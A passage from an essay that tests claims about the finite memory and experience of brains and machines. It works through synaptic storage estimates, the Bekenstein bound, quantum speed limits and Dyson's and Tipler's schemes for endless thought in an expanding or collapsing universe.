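Knight tries to cover these cases with an argument from quantum mechanics. Knight defines a measurement as something that leaves a lasting correlation, so physical states with different measurement results in their past can never become the same. Even if we accept this, the lasting trace need not be in anybody's brain. Light from the screen could carry away the last trace of the letter A. Knight leaves open whether the physical state behind an experience is that of some neurons, the whole brain, the planet or the universe. If that state can extend beyond the brain, the traces don't all have to fit into synapses, but if it can't, we need a reason to think that brains never lose them.

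Brains probably do lose information about past events. In *Optimal Learning Rules for Discrete Synapses*, Barrett and van Rossum (2008) cite evidence that synapses have a limited number of distinct strengths, and note that new memories then automatically overwrite old ones. For example, if a synapse is already at its maximum strength, an event that would have strengthened it leaves it unchanged, so the synapse keeps no trace of the event.

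Knight's figure of 4.7 bits per synapse comes from *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity* (Bartol, Bromer and colleagues, 2015), which compared pairs of synapses joining the same two nerve fibres. Because each pair had the same history of activity, any difference in size would show how imprecisely experience sets a synapse's strength. The sizes were nearly identical, although individual signals between neurons often fail. Bartol and colleagues calculated that a synapse would have to average its activity over several minutes to be this precise. At 15 frames a second, three minutes contain 2,700 frames, and many different sequences of frames could have the same average.

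Forgotten moments can still have effects. For example, people who have forgotten their swimming lessons can still swim. But if two pasts leave the brain in exactly the same state, they also lead to the same experience, assuming that experience can't differ unless the brain does. We can't learn by introspection how often this happens, because nobody can compare their present experience with the one they would have had if a single moment of their childhood had been different.

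### How much a brain can hold

Even if we accept the n × L rule, Knight's figures imply that the brain would take about 30 years to fill its 2.8 × 10^15 bits at 3 million bits a second. The argument therefore gives us no reason to doubt that a 25-year-old's brain is a digital computer. Knight also counts frames 24 hours a day. If we leave out eight hours of sleep a night, the brain wouldn't run out of room until about age 45.

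The total depends heavily on touch, which makes up about 85% of L before rounding. Knight reduces a picture of 50 million bits to 25,000, partly because neighbouring points tend to be alike, but makes no similar reduction for touch. Yet neighbouring patches of skin often feel alike too. If we cut the figure for touch to a tenth, a century of frames comes to about 1.9 × 10^15 bits, which would fit.

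The estimate for the brain is also uncertain. Knight presents it as an upper bound, but Bartol and colleagues describe their figure as a lower bound on what one synapse can store, and they measured it in the hippocampus of rats. Knight also cites them for a limit of 2.7 × 10^15 bits on the whole brain, but their paper gives no such total. Scientific American's *New Estimate Boosts the Human Brain's Memory Capacity 10-Fold* covered their work and gave a figure of about a quadrillion bytes, or 8 × 10^15 bits. With that much memory, the shortfall would begin at about age 85, even for someone who never slept.

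Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, assume fewer synapses and get a lower figure of 5 × 10^14 bits, which Knight's frames would fill in about five years. Counting the states of synapses may also be the wrong method. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* points out that a brain can also store information in where its synapses grow, but distinguishes the number of states a synapse could have from the amount of information a network can store and safely retrieve.

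Knight also cites the psychologist Thomas K. Landauer for a lifetime storage capacity of 10^13 to 10^14 bits. But Landauer's *How Much Do People Remember?* (1986) gives estimates of around 10^9 bits, at least 10,000 times lower. These are estimates of what people remember, and Landauer suggested that the brain's "hardware" could hold far more. The same distinction appears in the title of a 1988 follow-up, *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities*.

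*How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) describes how Landauer reached one such estimate from experiments on memory for text, pictures, words and music. Minutes or days after seeing or hearing the material, people took tests sensitive enough to detect even vague memories. To allow for lucky guesses, researchers often compared their scores with those of people who had never encountered the material. Whatever the material, people retained about two bits per second spent on it. At that rate, a person would retain somewhat over 10^9 bits in a lifetime.

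In Myhill and Nerode's terms, these tests measure how many pasts people can still tell apart. Two bits a second is a tiny fraction of Knight's 3 million, but the tests could miss some traces of the past. For example, Merkle notes that Landauer didn't measure how much people learn when they learn to ride a bicycle.

Zheng and Meister use a higher rate of 10 bits a second, based on what people can take in and act on at their best. One memory champion learned the order of a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds, which is about 18 bits a second. Someone who learned at 10 bits a second for 100 years, without sleeping, would acquire about 3 × 10^10 bits, which would fit on a cheap memory stick.

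Zheng and Meister accept that the brain might also store a great deal unconsciously, but they know of no convincing account of how. They discuss kittens raised among vertical stripes, whose visual cortex partly rewired itself. If the kittens saw only lines within 20 degrees of vertical, learning that range perfectly would take about two bits, because it narrows the possible orientations from 180 degrees to 40. That is only one kind of unconscious learning, and others could need more storage. But if 10 bits a second is roughly right, someone who never slept or forgot anything would take nearly nine million years to fill the 2.8 × 10^15 bits that Knight allows for the brain.

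## How many states and steps can physics give a machine?

Estimates based on synapses apply only to brains. Physics also sets a limit, a much higher one, on how much information any object could hold, whatever it is made of. This is the *Bekenstein bound*:

I ≤ 2πRE/(ħc ln 2)

Here I is the information in bits, R is the radius of a sphere that the object fits inside, E is the object's total energy, including its mass energy mc², ħ is the reduced Planck constant and c is the speed of light. Since I bits allow 2^I states, an object with finite size and energy has only finitely many states that a measurement could reliably distinguish.

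### Where the bound comes from

The physicist Jacob Bekenstein, in *How does the entropy/information bound work?*, traces the entropy bound to a 1981 thought experiment about dropping objects into black holes. An object's entropy is the logarithm of the number of states it could be in, so it measures how much information the object could hold. Black holes also have entropy, which depends on their size. According to the generalised second law of thermodynamics, the entropy of black holes plus the entropy of everything outside them never decreases.

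Bekenstein's lecture *Quantum Information and Quantum Black Holes* includes a simple version of the argument:

1. Drop an object into a black hole a few times its size. Start it so far away that, during the fall, the hole radiates away as much energy as the object has.
2. The hole gains the object's energy and loses the same amount as radiation. It ends up with the same mass as before, and therefore the same entropy.
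3. The object's entropy has gone, and the radiation has taken its place. The total can't have fallen, so the radiation must have at least as much entropy as the object had.
4. The radiation's entropy is roughly its energy divided by the hole's temperature, and larger holes are colder. Since we matched the hole's size to the object's, the object's entropy can't exceed some multiple of R × E.

This version gives a limit up to 100 times looser than the formula above. More careful versions get closer to it.

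The bound applies to complete, isolated objects whose own gravity is weak. "Complete" means counting the energy of every part. The physicist Don Page proposed a counterexample in which perfectly conducting walls divide a sphere into n thin shells. A single photon could then be in any of about 3n states, so adding walls seems to keep adding states for about the same energy. Bekenstein replies that Page left out the energy of the walls, which can confine light only if they contain enough charged particles. With 100 shells, the photon's entropy is about 5.7 (in natural units), while the mass of the walls raises the bound above 200 million.

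Bekenstein thought nobody still disputed the bound under these conditions, but Hayden and Wang (2023), in *What exactly does Bekenstein bound?*, are more cautious. The version that physicists have proved, due to Horacio Casini, concerns how well measurements inside a region can distinguish the matter there from empty space. Hayden and Wang call it "folklore" that the bound limits information of every kind. They tested this with a sender who can use all of space and an accelerating receiver who can access only part of it. Ordinary bits and quantum bits obeyed the bound. But "zero-bits", which let the receiver check whether a quantum state matches a particular one without being able to reconstruct it, could exceed the bound by any amount if there were enough kinds of particle. The exception disappeared once they restricted the sender's space and energy as well. A self-contained machine has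 to write and read its memory in the same limited space, so this exception probably doesn't help it.

### A machine the size of a brain

Suppose a machine has a mass of 1.5 kg and fits within 10 cm of its centre, roughly like a human brain. Its energy is about 1.35 × 10^17 joules, so it can hold at most

2π × 0.1 × (1.35 × 10^17) / (1.05 × 10^-34 × 3 × 10^8 × 0.693) ≈ 4 × 10^42 bits.

A living brain isn't isolated, because blood and heat flow in and out. But we could apply the bound to a whole person in a sealed capsule. For 70 kg within a radius of one metre, the bound is about 2 × 10^45 bits, which is still finite.

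No brain or computer comes anywhere near these figures:

| What we count | Bits |
|---|---|
| Bekenstein bound for 1.5 kg within 10 cm | 4 × 10^42 |
| Thermal entropy of 1.5 kg of water at room temperature | 6 × 10^26 |
| Strengths of all the synapses in a brain (Knight's figures) | 3 × 10^15 |
| Memory of an eight-gigabyte laptop | 6 × 10^10 |
| What a person retains in a lifetime (Landauer's estimate) | 10^9 |

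The top figure is so large because it counts every arrangement with the same energy that fits inside the sphere, including those in which the matter has turned into extremely hot radiation. According to *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity* (Borsten and Kim, 2026), a memory that reached the limit would be a black hole.

Even the thermal entropy corresponds to far more states than anyone could use. Bekenstein compares a chemist and an engineer studying a piece of iron. The chemist counts the arrangements of its atoms. The engineer wants to use the iron in magnetic tape, so she counts only the magnetic states of whole regions, each containing a huge number of atoms. Both counts are correct, but the engineer's is much smaller.

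In *Optimizing entropy bounds for macroscopic systems*, Bekenstein (2014) accepts that the universal bound is too loose to help design a computer memory, and derives a tighter bound for ordinary matter that leaves out the energy stored as mass. The new bound is lower by a factor of roughly the speed of light divided by the speed of sound in the material. For a brain, which is mostly water, that factor is about 200,000, which would bring the limit down to around 10^37 bits.

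### Can continuous quantities escape the limit?

Classical physics sets no limit on how much information a region can hold. For example, a tape's first cell could be half a metre wide, its second a quarter of a metre, and its nth 1/2^n metres. Because 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = 1, infinitely many cells would fit into one metre. A machine that could write in all of them would have unlimited memory in a finite space.

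Quantum mechanics prevents this. The 33rd cell is about as wide as an atom, so any later mark would have to be smaller still. Confining a particle to a smaller space takes more energy. In very narrow cells the minimum is roughly ħc divided by the width, so each cell needs twice as much energy as the one before. A mark in the 100th cell would need about 40,000 joules, enough to bring half a cup of water to the boil. By about the 116th cell, the energy would be so concentrated that physicists would expect it to form a black hole wider than the cell. The tape could therefore hold about 115 bits. A metre of tape divided into equal cells the width of an atom would hold about 10 billion.

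Noise limits how long a number a machine can store in a single continuous quantity, such as a voltage. If a voltage between 0 and 1 volt fluctuates randomly by about a millivolt, we can distinguish about 1,000 levels, or about ten bits. To get another ten bits with the same noise, we would need a range of about 1,000 volts. This takes a million times as much energy, since the energy stored in a capacitor grows with the square of the voltage. Cooling the circuit or averaging many measurements would reduce the noise, but each further bit would require halving it again.

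Borsten and Kim consider a more exotic memory, which stores a number as the value of a field that can take any value in empty space. The machine would create a bubble in which the field has a different value from its surroundings. If the difference is too large, the energy in the bubble's edge makes the bubble collapse under its own gravity. Several conjectures from string theory also imply that the laws of physics inside the bubble would change, and the machine might stop working. These effects limit the range of values but not how precisely the machine could read them. To limit the precision, Borsten and Kim mostly work backwards from the Bekenstein bound, so that part of their argument isn't independent evidence for the bound.

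A defender of continuous minds could better reply that quantum states themselves vary continuously. A quantum bit can have any chance between 0 and 1 of giving the answer 1 when measured, so it has infinitely many possible states. The Bekenstein bound limits only how many states a measurement can tell apart with certainty. No measurement can do this for two overlapping states, and only one ordinary bit can be read from a quantum bit on its own. If experience depends on the exact quantum state, a machine of fixed size and energy could keep having slightly different experiences forever.

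This is consistent with the claim that experience can't differ without a physical difference. But the machine couldn't reliably remember or report most of these changes, since a reliable record could be used to distinguish the states. The defender has to accept that a mind could keep having new experiences forever without being able to notice that most of them are new. That isn't absurd, because two shades of grey might look very slightly different to someone who can't tell which is which. But the defender does have to give up a computational theory on which only reliably distinguishable states matter.

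### How many steps per second?

A machine's energy also limits how quickly it can change. Margolus and Levitin showed in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution* that a system with average energy E above its lowest possible level can pass through at most 2E/(πħ) perfectly distinguishable states per second.

The simplest system that reaches this limit has two energy levels, 0 and ε, and is in an equal combination of both. The two parts behave like waves that get out of step. After a time πħ/ε they are exactly opposed, and a measurement can reliably distinguish the system's new state from its first. The system's average energy E is ε/2, so this time equals πħ/(2E), the minimum the formula allows. An older limit depends on the spread of a system's energy instead of its average. Levitin and Toffoli (2009), in *The fundamental limit on the rate of quantum dynamics*, combined the two limits and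 proved that the result cannot be made stricter.

For our 1.5 kg machine, the limit is about 8 × 10^50 states per second. If all 86 billion neurons in a brain fired 1,000 times a second, they would produce fewer than 10^14 firings per second. Computers are also far below the limit, partly because each operation in an electronic computer moves millions of electrons, as *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (2025) points out. The formula also doesn't guarantee that any machine could reach the limit while doing something useful. *Quantum Frequential Computing* (2024) notes that a computer needs much more structure than a system that merely runs through a series of distinguishable states.

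The formula also might not limit computing speed at all. *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy* (2017) argues that energy alone sets no limit, because a computation with a given spread of energy could run arbitrarily fast. A limit requires a further assumption, such as a maximum density of quantum bits.

The Bekenstein bound also leads to a speed limit. *Area-Information Trade-Offs in Acceleration Radiation from Atoms Falling into Black Holes* (2026) combines it with the time light takes to cross the sphere, 2R/c. Dividing the maximum number of bits by this time cancels the radius and gives at most πE/(ħ ln 2) bits per second, or about 6 × 10^51 for our machine. This limit applies to sending messages and doesn't directly count computation steps, but it is within a factor of ten of the other figure.

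Even at 8 × 10^50 states per second, our machine would pass through only about 3 × 10^60 states in 100 years, and 201 bits would be enough to make each one different. Going through all the states that 4 × 10^42 bits allow would take a number of years with about 10^42 digits. The memory limit therefore matters only to a mind that lasts vastly longer than any ordinary lifespan, or forever.

### Can relativity provide more time?

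Clocks that move differently can record different amounts of time, so someone waiting for a slow computer might travel in a way that makes the wait shorter for them. Borsten and Kim ask how large this difference could be. In their simplest case, the computer coasts through space while the observer accelerates along a different route and meets it later. If the observer accelerates at 1 g for ten years by their own clock, the computer has about 169 years to work, or 17 times as long.

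Stronger acceleration would help more, but it has a side effect. To an accelerating observer, empty space appears to contain warm radiation, with a temperature proportional to the acceleration. An observer who can survive temperatures up to T, and who waits for a time τ, can speed up the computer by a factor α of at most

ln α ≤ πk_B Tτ/ħ,

where k_B is Boltzmann's constant. This limit is extremely generous. At 1 g, the temperature is only about 4 × 10^-20 degrees above absolute zero. To feel radiation at room temperature, the observer would have to accelerate at nearly 10^22 g, which would crush them long before the heat became a problem.

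The result matters more for schemes that seem to give a computer infinite time. In some solutions of Einstein's equations, the computer runs forever outside a rotating black hole while the observer falls in. Before reaching an inner boundary, the observer would receive every signal the computer ever sent, within a finite time by their own clock. But black holes slowly evaporate. To keep one from evaporating, we would have to surround it with radiation as warm as the hole, and a particle energetic enough to destroy the computer would eventually hit it. Borsten and Kim add that the observer would probably burn up at the inner boundary, though this relies on an unproved principle of quantum gravity. Without that principle, an observer could exceed the limit by falling through one black hole after another.

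(They set aside observers made purely of information. Someone could scan such an observer and send them as a beam of light, and they would experience no time at all on the way.)

These schemes would make little difference to a mind running on the computer. It would still live through its 169 years at the usual rate and with the usual memory, and only the person waiting outside would notice a change.

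### Why a machine can't tell all its own states apart

A mind has access to far fewer states than its machine has. *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (Fagan, 2026) argues that no system with a finite memory can distinguish all its own *microstates*, the exact physical states it could be in. A stable memory has to group many microstates together. For example, a memory cell might count any voltage below 0.4 volts as a 0 and any above 0.6 as a 1, so that small fluctuations don't change what it stores. A machine that reads only the stored 0 can't distinguish 0.1 volts from 0.2.

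Fagan adds that the machine can't always predict its own future either. Two microstates that count as the same 0 might develop differently, so that one stays a 0 and the other becomes a 1. Nothing in the machine's memory would have shown which would happen.

The first result follows almost immediately from the assumption that each stored value corresponds to many microstates. That is true of every practical memory, though it needn't be true of an ideal one that used all its distinguishable states. *The View from Within* (2026) reaches a related conclusion. Under some assumptions about measurement, observers made of classical particles can't learn certain things even with full access to their own physical state.

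Fagan also uses "consciousness" in an unusual sense, to mean how much useful work a system gets from each unit of information it preserves. The argument therefore shows that the system couldn't record in its memory the difference between two microstates with the same stored values, but not that the two must feel the same.

### A ceiling on experience

The Bekenstein bound limits how many distinguishable states an object could have, and most of those states would have nothing to do with a mind. It allows our machine 2^(4 × 10^42) states, many of which would destroy any brain or computer. Others differ only in the position of a few water molecules. On the computational theory, such differences matter only if they affect the computation.

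The bound would be the same for a 1.5 kg copy of Turing's wheel that fitted within 10 cm. Even if each of the wheel's three positions came with a different experience, the wheel would have only three kinds of experience, however many states its atoms could be in. So if experience depends only on distinguishable physical states, the bound limits our machine to at most 2^(4 × 10^42) kinds of momentary experience, but it gives no reason to think the true number is close to that.

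The bound also rises if the machine grows. It is proportional to R × E, so doubling the machine's radius doubles the bound even if its energy stays the same. The physicist Freeman Dyson imagined a form of life that could use this by spreading out as a growing cloud. Whether such growth could continue forever depends on how much of the universe the machine can reach, which can't be calculated from the formula. Bekenstein also warns that the bound may not hold for large pieces of the universe.

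## Could finite energy or finite time support endless experience?

A mind with a fixed store of energy could make it last longer by thinking more slowly. If slower thoughts also took less energy each, the store might be enough for an endless number of them. Dyson (1979) worked out in *Time without end* how this could happen in an expanding universe.

Dyson's scheme is for an open universe, which in the simplest models is infinite and expands and cools forever. A closed universe has a finite volume and eventually collapses. Cosmologists did not know at the time which kind ours was. The scheme also assumes that consciousness depends on a brain's structure and not on its material. If it depended on the material, minds would always need flesh, blood and liquid water, and would die out when the energy to keep them warm ran out.

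### Why colder thoughts are cheaper

Suppose we copy a living creature exactly, but with every energy halved, and put the copy in surroundings at half the absolute temperature. In quantum mechanics, a system with every energy halved changes half as fast. Dyson assumed that the copy would be alive and would have the same experiences at half the speed. He admitted that no experiment could yet test this "biological scaling hypothesis". The hypothesis compares different creatures, each built for its own temperature, whereas a single creature such as a snake slows down far more sharply as it cools.

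On this hypothesis, a creature builds up subjective time, measured by how much experience it gets through, at a rate proportional to its temperature T:

u = f ∫ T dt

Dyson chose the constant f so that a creature at 300 K, roughly human temperature, has one moment of experience per second. At 3 K it would have one every 100 seconds.

Each moment also takes less energy at a lower temperature. Dyson assumed that a creature produces a fixed amount of entropy, Q, in every moment, which he used as a measure of its complexity. This takes energy kQT, where k is Boltzmann's constant. A person gives off about 200 joules per second at 300 K, which makes Q about 10^23 bits. At 3 K, each moment would take two joules. Since the moments would also come 100 times more slowly, the creature would use energy 10,000 times more slowly than a person does.

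But the creature must shed its waste heat. Dyson showed that the maximum power a body can radiate is proportional to its number of electrons and to the cube of its temperature. If the temperature halves, the creature produces a quarter as much heat but can radiate only an eighth as much. Below a certain temperature, it produces heat faster than it can radiate it. For a society with a billion electrons for each bit of complexity, this limit is about 10^-21 K. Each moment at that temperature would still use a fixed amount of energy, so a finite store would eventually run out.

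### Sleeping for longer and longer

Dyson's solution was hibernation. While the creature sleeps it produces almost no heat, but its radiator can go on losing the heat from when it was awake. If the creature is awake for a fraction g of the time, then

u = f ∫ gT dt and E = kfQ ∫ gT² dt,

where E is the total energy it uses. The energy formula has one more factor of temperature because colder moments are cheaper. The average heat production is now proportional to gT², so the creature can stay cool at any temperature if g falls in proportion to T.

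Now let T and g both fall as t^-p, where t is the age of the universe:

u ∝ ∫ t^-2p dt and E ∝ ∫ t^-3p dt.

The sum of t^-n over all future time is infinite when n is at most 1 and finite when n is greater than 1. Subjective time is therefore infinite if p is at most 1/2, and the energy used is finite if p is greater than 1/3. Any p above 1/3 and up to 1/2 gives endless experience for a finite amount of energy.

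With p = 1/2, for example, the creature's rates of experience at times 1, 2, 3, ... are 1, 1/2, 1/3, ..., and the sum of these rates eventually passes any limit. Its rates of energy use are 1, 0.35, 0.19, ..., and their sum never passes 2.62.

Dyson's example used p = 3/8. If the creature starts at 300 K and fully awake, it will have cooled to about 9.5 K by the time the universe is 10,000 times its present age. It will then be awake 3% of the time and have one moment of experience every 1,000 seconds on average. Its total experience doubles each time the universe becomes 16 times older. Dyson estimated that a society as complex as the whole human species could live forever in this way on about as much energy as the sun radiates in eight hours.

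The creature must also stay warmer than its surroundings, or it can't lose heat to them. Freese and Kinney, in *The Ultimate Fate of Life in an Accelerating Universe*, point out that it can stay warmer in a universe that contains mainly matter, because the background radiation cools as t^-2/3, faster than the creature needs to cool.

### A minimum temperature and a finite supply of matter

In 1998 astronomers found evidence that the universe's expansion is speeding up. The simplest explanation is a *cosmological constant*, an energy of empty space that doesn't thin out as space expands. Soon afterwards, Krauss and Starkman argued in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* that Dyson's scheme would fail in such a universe, and probably in any other.

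A universe with a cosmological constant contains faint radiation whose temperature never falls. The physicist Frank Tipler calculates this temperature as about 2 × 10^-30 K in *The Ultimate Future of the Universe, Black Hole Event Horizon Topologies, Holography*. At that temperature, a moment of human experience would use about 1.5 × 10^-30 joules by Dyson's formula, so the energy in an apple would sustain about 10^28 years of experience. But even the energy in a galaxy couldn't sustain experience forever. The creature couldn't live off the radiation either, because cooling something enough to absorb it would take more energy than the radiation supplied.

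This objection doesn't apply if dark energy, which drives the acceleration, slowly thins out. Freese and Kinney show that in the simplest models of this kind the minimum temperature falls as 1/t, which is fast enough for Dyson's scheme. In some other models it falls too slowly, so the scheme's prospects depend heavily on what dark energy turns out to be.

Krauss and Starkman also argue that a civilisation could collect only a finite amount of matter and energy, even without a cosmological constant. They imagine machines that mine space for matter and use it to build more machines. As the universe expands, matter thins out, so each machine has to draw on an ever larger volume. Its gravity can pull matter in only from a limited region, because the expansion carries everything else away. The one possible exception is a flat universe dominated by matter, where larger and larger structures might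 keep forming. In that case, they argue, everything within the civilisation's reach would end up in a black hole.

Barrow and Hervik, in *Indefinite Information Processing in Ever-expanding Universes*, found another source of energy. If an open universe expands at slightly different rates in different directions, radiation cools by different amounts depending on which way it travels. A machine could run on these temperature differences and process an unlimited amount of information. A cosmological constant would also prevent this, because it evens out the expansion too quickly.

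Dyson's calculation already assumed a finite supply of energy, so a limit on what a civilisation can collect doesn't invalidate it. But the limit does restrict memory, because a mind that can never have more than a fixed number of atoms can't keep building new memory cells.

### Failing alarm clocks

A hibernating mind needs something to wake it. An alarm clock has to keep running while the mind is asleep, so the clock can't save energy by hibernating too. According to Krauss and Starkman, it would also have its own minimum working temperature.

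The clock might also break while the mind was asleep and unable to repair it. If the clock had a one-in-a-million chance of failing during each sleep, it would almost certainly fail within several million sleeps, and the mind would never wake. To have any chance of always waking, the mind would need a clock that became more reliable with each sleep. For example, if the chance of failure was 1/4 in the first sleep, 1/9 in the second, 1/16 in the third and so on, the mind would have a 50% chance of waking from all of infinitely many sleeps. But Krauss and Starkman argue that a clock with a finite number of particles can't keep becoming more reliable without limit, because random quantum events will eventually disrupt it. Such events could also destroy the mind.

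Losing heat is also difficult for very cold bodies. At a billionth of a degree above absolute zero, thermal radiation has a wavelength of about 3,000 kilometres. Dyson's formula for the power a body can radiate no longer holds when the wavelength is much larger than the body, so the mind would have to grow as it cooled.

### The heat cost of erasing memory

Perhaps a mind could avoid the problem by computing without producing heat. In principle, a computer can do this if it runs slowly enough and its rules are invertible. But clearing a memory cell isn't invertible, because it removes the difference between a 0 and a 1. The laws of physics don't allow two different states of an isolated system to become the same, so the difference must survive outside the cell. It ends up in the random motions of the surroundings, as heat.

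Erasing one bit of information at temperature T gives off at least kT ln 2 of heat, or about 3 × 10^-21 joules at room temperature. This limit is called *Landauer's principle*, after the physicist Rolf Landauer, not the psychologist who studied human memory. A mind with fixed memory that keeps taking in new information has to keep erasing old information, so it has to keep giving off heat.

The minimum energy that Landauer's principle requires to erase a bit falls with temperature. Suppose a mind erases its first bit at 300 K, its second at a quarter of that temperature, its third at a ninth, and so on. The minimum energy for the entire infinite series is less than twice the energy for the first erasure. *Universe creation on a computer* similarly argues that if the temperature of an expanding universe falls to zero, a finite amount of energy may be enough to process an infinite number of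 bits. Landauer's principle therefore rules out Dyson's scheme only if something stops the mind from getting colder.

### Running out of energy levels

Krauss and Starkman think quantum mechanics would prevent endless experience on finite energy. A system in a fixed space can have only certain energies, with gaps between them. Each time the mind erases something, it gives off heat and drops to a lower energy level. To do this infinitely often on finite energy, it would need something a system in a fixed space doesn't have, which is infinitely many levels crowded closer and closer together, like a staircase one metre high with steps of 1/2 metre, 1/4 metre, 1/8 metre and so on without end.

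According to Krauss and Starkman, no finite system has energy levels like this. For example, an electron in a box one metre wide has a gap above its lowest level that corresponds to a temperature of about 10^-14 K. If the box gets much colder than that, the electron will almost always be in its lowest level and can't process anything. The mind could use stored energy to raise the electron again, but each time would take at least as much energy as the gap, so a finite store would run out after a finite number of times.

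The argument is convincing for a machine that stays the same size. But the gap between energy levels is 100 times smaller in a box ten times as wide, so a machine that kept growing might never run out of levels.

### Endless computation without endless novelty

Krauss and Starkman make two separate claims about what a finite system can do:

- It can't carry out infinitely many computations on a finite amount of energy.
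- Even if it could, only finitely many of its computations would be different from one another.

The claim about the total number of computations would rule out endless duration, but it relies on disputed arguments about heat, clocks and energy levels. The claim about the number of different computations needs much less physics, though it would rule out only endless novelty. If a mind's memory has a fixed limit, the pigeonhole principle is enough to establish this second claim.

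An ideal reversible machine could run forever without endless novelty. For example, a perfect three-bit machine following the rule x → x + 3 mod 8 could cycle through its eight numbers forever without erasing anything. Krauss and Starkman accept that an existence like this, "even nirvana", might be possible, but they don't think it should count as life.

Dyson's calculation has the opposite gap, since it shows that total subjective time can be infinite but not that this time includes anything new. A creature capable of only three experiences could cool down and hibernate on the same schedule. Dyson knew this, and thought immortality hardly worth having if one eventually had to erase every trace of one's origins to make room for new experiences.

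### Dyson's growing cloud

When a journalist asked Dyson about the disagreement in 1999, he said of Krauss and Starkman that "they think digital and I think analogue" (Brooks, 1999, *Receding stars will leave us out in the cold*). He explained the reply more fully in *Is Life Analog or Digital?* (Dyson, 2001). He accepted the argument about energy levels for digital life, such as a mind running on silicon chips, and for any system that stores its information in a fixed volume, but he thought a different kind of life could survive.

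Dyson's example was the Black Cloud from a novel by the astronomer Fred Hoyle. The cloud consists of dust grains in empty space that interact through electric and magnetic forces. The electric and gravitational energies between grains are inversely proportional to the distance between them, so the cloud has to expand as it cools. Dyson stated that the number of quantum states available to each grain then grows as the 3/2 power of the cloud's size.

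We can check this by counting states. The number available to a grain is proportional to the volume it can move in, multiplied by the range of momentum it can have in each of the three directions. If the cloud becomes four times as wide, its volume increases 64 times. The temperature falls to a quarter, which halves the typical momentum in each direction and so divides the number of states by eight. Each grain therefore has 64/8 = 8 times as many states as before, which matches 4^(3/2). Each grain has gained three bits, although the cloud is colder and has the same number of grains.

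The cloud could also grow without its signals taking more moments to cross it. Signals take four times as long to cross a cloud four times as wide, but on Dyson's hypothesis the cloud also thinks four times more slowly.

### Is the cloud analog or just growing?

Dyson attributed the cloud's advantage to its being analog. To support this, he cited a theorem by the mathematicians Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards that a simple analog device could, in theory, measure numbers that no digital computer can calculate. But he admitted that the theorem doesn't prove analog life would survive better in the cold.

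An analog device of fixed size would fail just as a digital one would. The needle of a dial sealed in a box may seem to have a continuous range of positions, but the whole system has a lowest energy level with a gap above it. Once the system is cold enough, it freezes like the electron.

A digital system could also use the cloud's growth. Suppose we divide the cloud into numbered cells and record only which cell each grain is in. In quantum mechanics, colder grains are more spread out, so the cells have to get wider. In a cloud four times as wide, the cells must be twice as wide. Twice as many cells then fit along each side, or eight times as many in total, the same increase as in Dyson's analog cloud.

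So the answer depends on growth, not on whether the processing is analog. In *The Illusion of Immortality in a Physical Universe*, published in Creative Nonfiction, Krauss comes close to agreeing. He accepts that a civilisation with finite energy could go on thinking if the gaps between its energy levels kept shrinking. Freese and Kinney argue that the gaps would keep shrinking in some universes because the cosmic horizon, the distance beyond which nothing can ever affect us, keeps getting further away. Longer waves then fit inside it, adding new, lower energy levels. They call this argument speculative and doubt whether such a system is really finite.

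Freese and Kinney nevertheless conclude that a finite system can store only a finite number of memories, because it can't collect more material in an accelerating universe. This conclusion doesn't follow if the same material keeps gaining usable states, unless the mind can use those states only to get rid of heat.

If the cloud could use its new states as memory, even one grain would in principle gain states quickly enough to avoid repetition. In Dyson's example with p = 3/8, the cloud's size grows as t^(3/8), so the number of states per grain grows as t^(9/16). Each grain therefore gains a little over half a bit each time the universe doubles in age. The cloud's total number of moments grows as t^(1/4), so it needs only another quarter of a bit per doubling to give each moment a different state.

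But the cloud couldn't remember much of its life. To keep one new bit from every moment, its memory would have to grow as t^1/4, which eventually exceeds the capacity of any fixed number of grains that each gain half a bit per doubling. Dyson had already accepted a similar limit in 1979, when he suggested storing information in quantities such as the angle between two stars. He expected this memory to grow as the logarithm of time, so it could keep taking in permanent knowledge, but only very slowly.

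The cloud might not be able to think at all. Dyson showed how the number of available states could grow, but he didn't design a way for the grains to store memories, correct errors or carry on the same computation as they drifted apart. To have extendable memory as defined earlier, the cloud would need rules that worked at every size. Dyson did claim that random quantum disturbances would be unimportant in such a cloud, which would answer one of the objections about alarm clocks.

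Nor could the cloud grow forever in a universe with a cosmological constant. If gravity held it together and it had the same mass as the sun, the expansion of space would pull its edges away once its radius passed about 360 light years. Dyson's reply therefore rescues the scheme only in a universe where the acceleration fades. Even the total information that anyone could process would be limited if the acceleration continued, as *Universal Limits on Computation* argues. (Some physicists look for a different kind of survival. *Eternal inflation, black holes, and the future of civilizations* sides with Krauss and Starkman, and considers whether a dying civilisation could pass on its knowledge to a new one.)

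### Tipler's Omega Point

Dyson thought that endless experience was impossible in a closed universe. As it collapses, its background temperature rises as τ^-2/3, where τ is the time left. A creature that warmed up with it would think faster and faster, but would still have only a finite number of thoughts left. If it was having one thought per second when one second was left, it would have only three more. It would also need infinite energy to have them, because the rate at which it used energy would rise as τ^-4/3.

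Tipler (1989), in *The Omega Point as Eschaton*, argued that a mind could have infinitely many thoughts in a finite time. Suppose it thinks at a rate of 1/τ thoughts per second, where τ is the number of seconds left before the universe ends. It then has about 2.3 thoughts between one second and a tenth of a second before the end, and another 2.3 between a tenth and a hundredth. Each further tenfold drop in τ adds another 2.3, without limit.

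A mind that thinks this fast needs unlimited energy, which Tipler expected to get from the collapse. A collapsing universe usually shrinks at different rates in different directions, so radiation becomes hotter in some directions than in others. An engine could run on this temperature difference, as in Barrow and Hervik's expanding universe. Energy is still conserved because, as Tipler (2007) explains in *Intelligent Life in Cosmology*, gravitational energy is negative and becomes more negative as the universe shrinks, which leaves more positive energy for other uses.

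For Tipler, life continues forever only if information processing continues until the end of time, the total amount processed is infinite, and the amount stored grows without limit. He adds the storage requirement to rule out a finite-state machine that repeats itself. His aim is more ambitious than Dyson's calculation because it includes endless novelty as well as endless duration.

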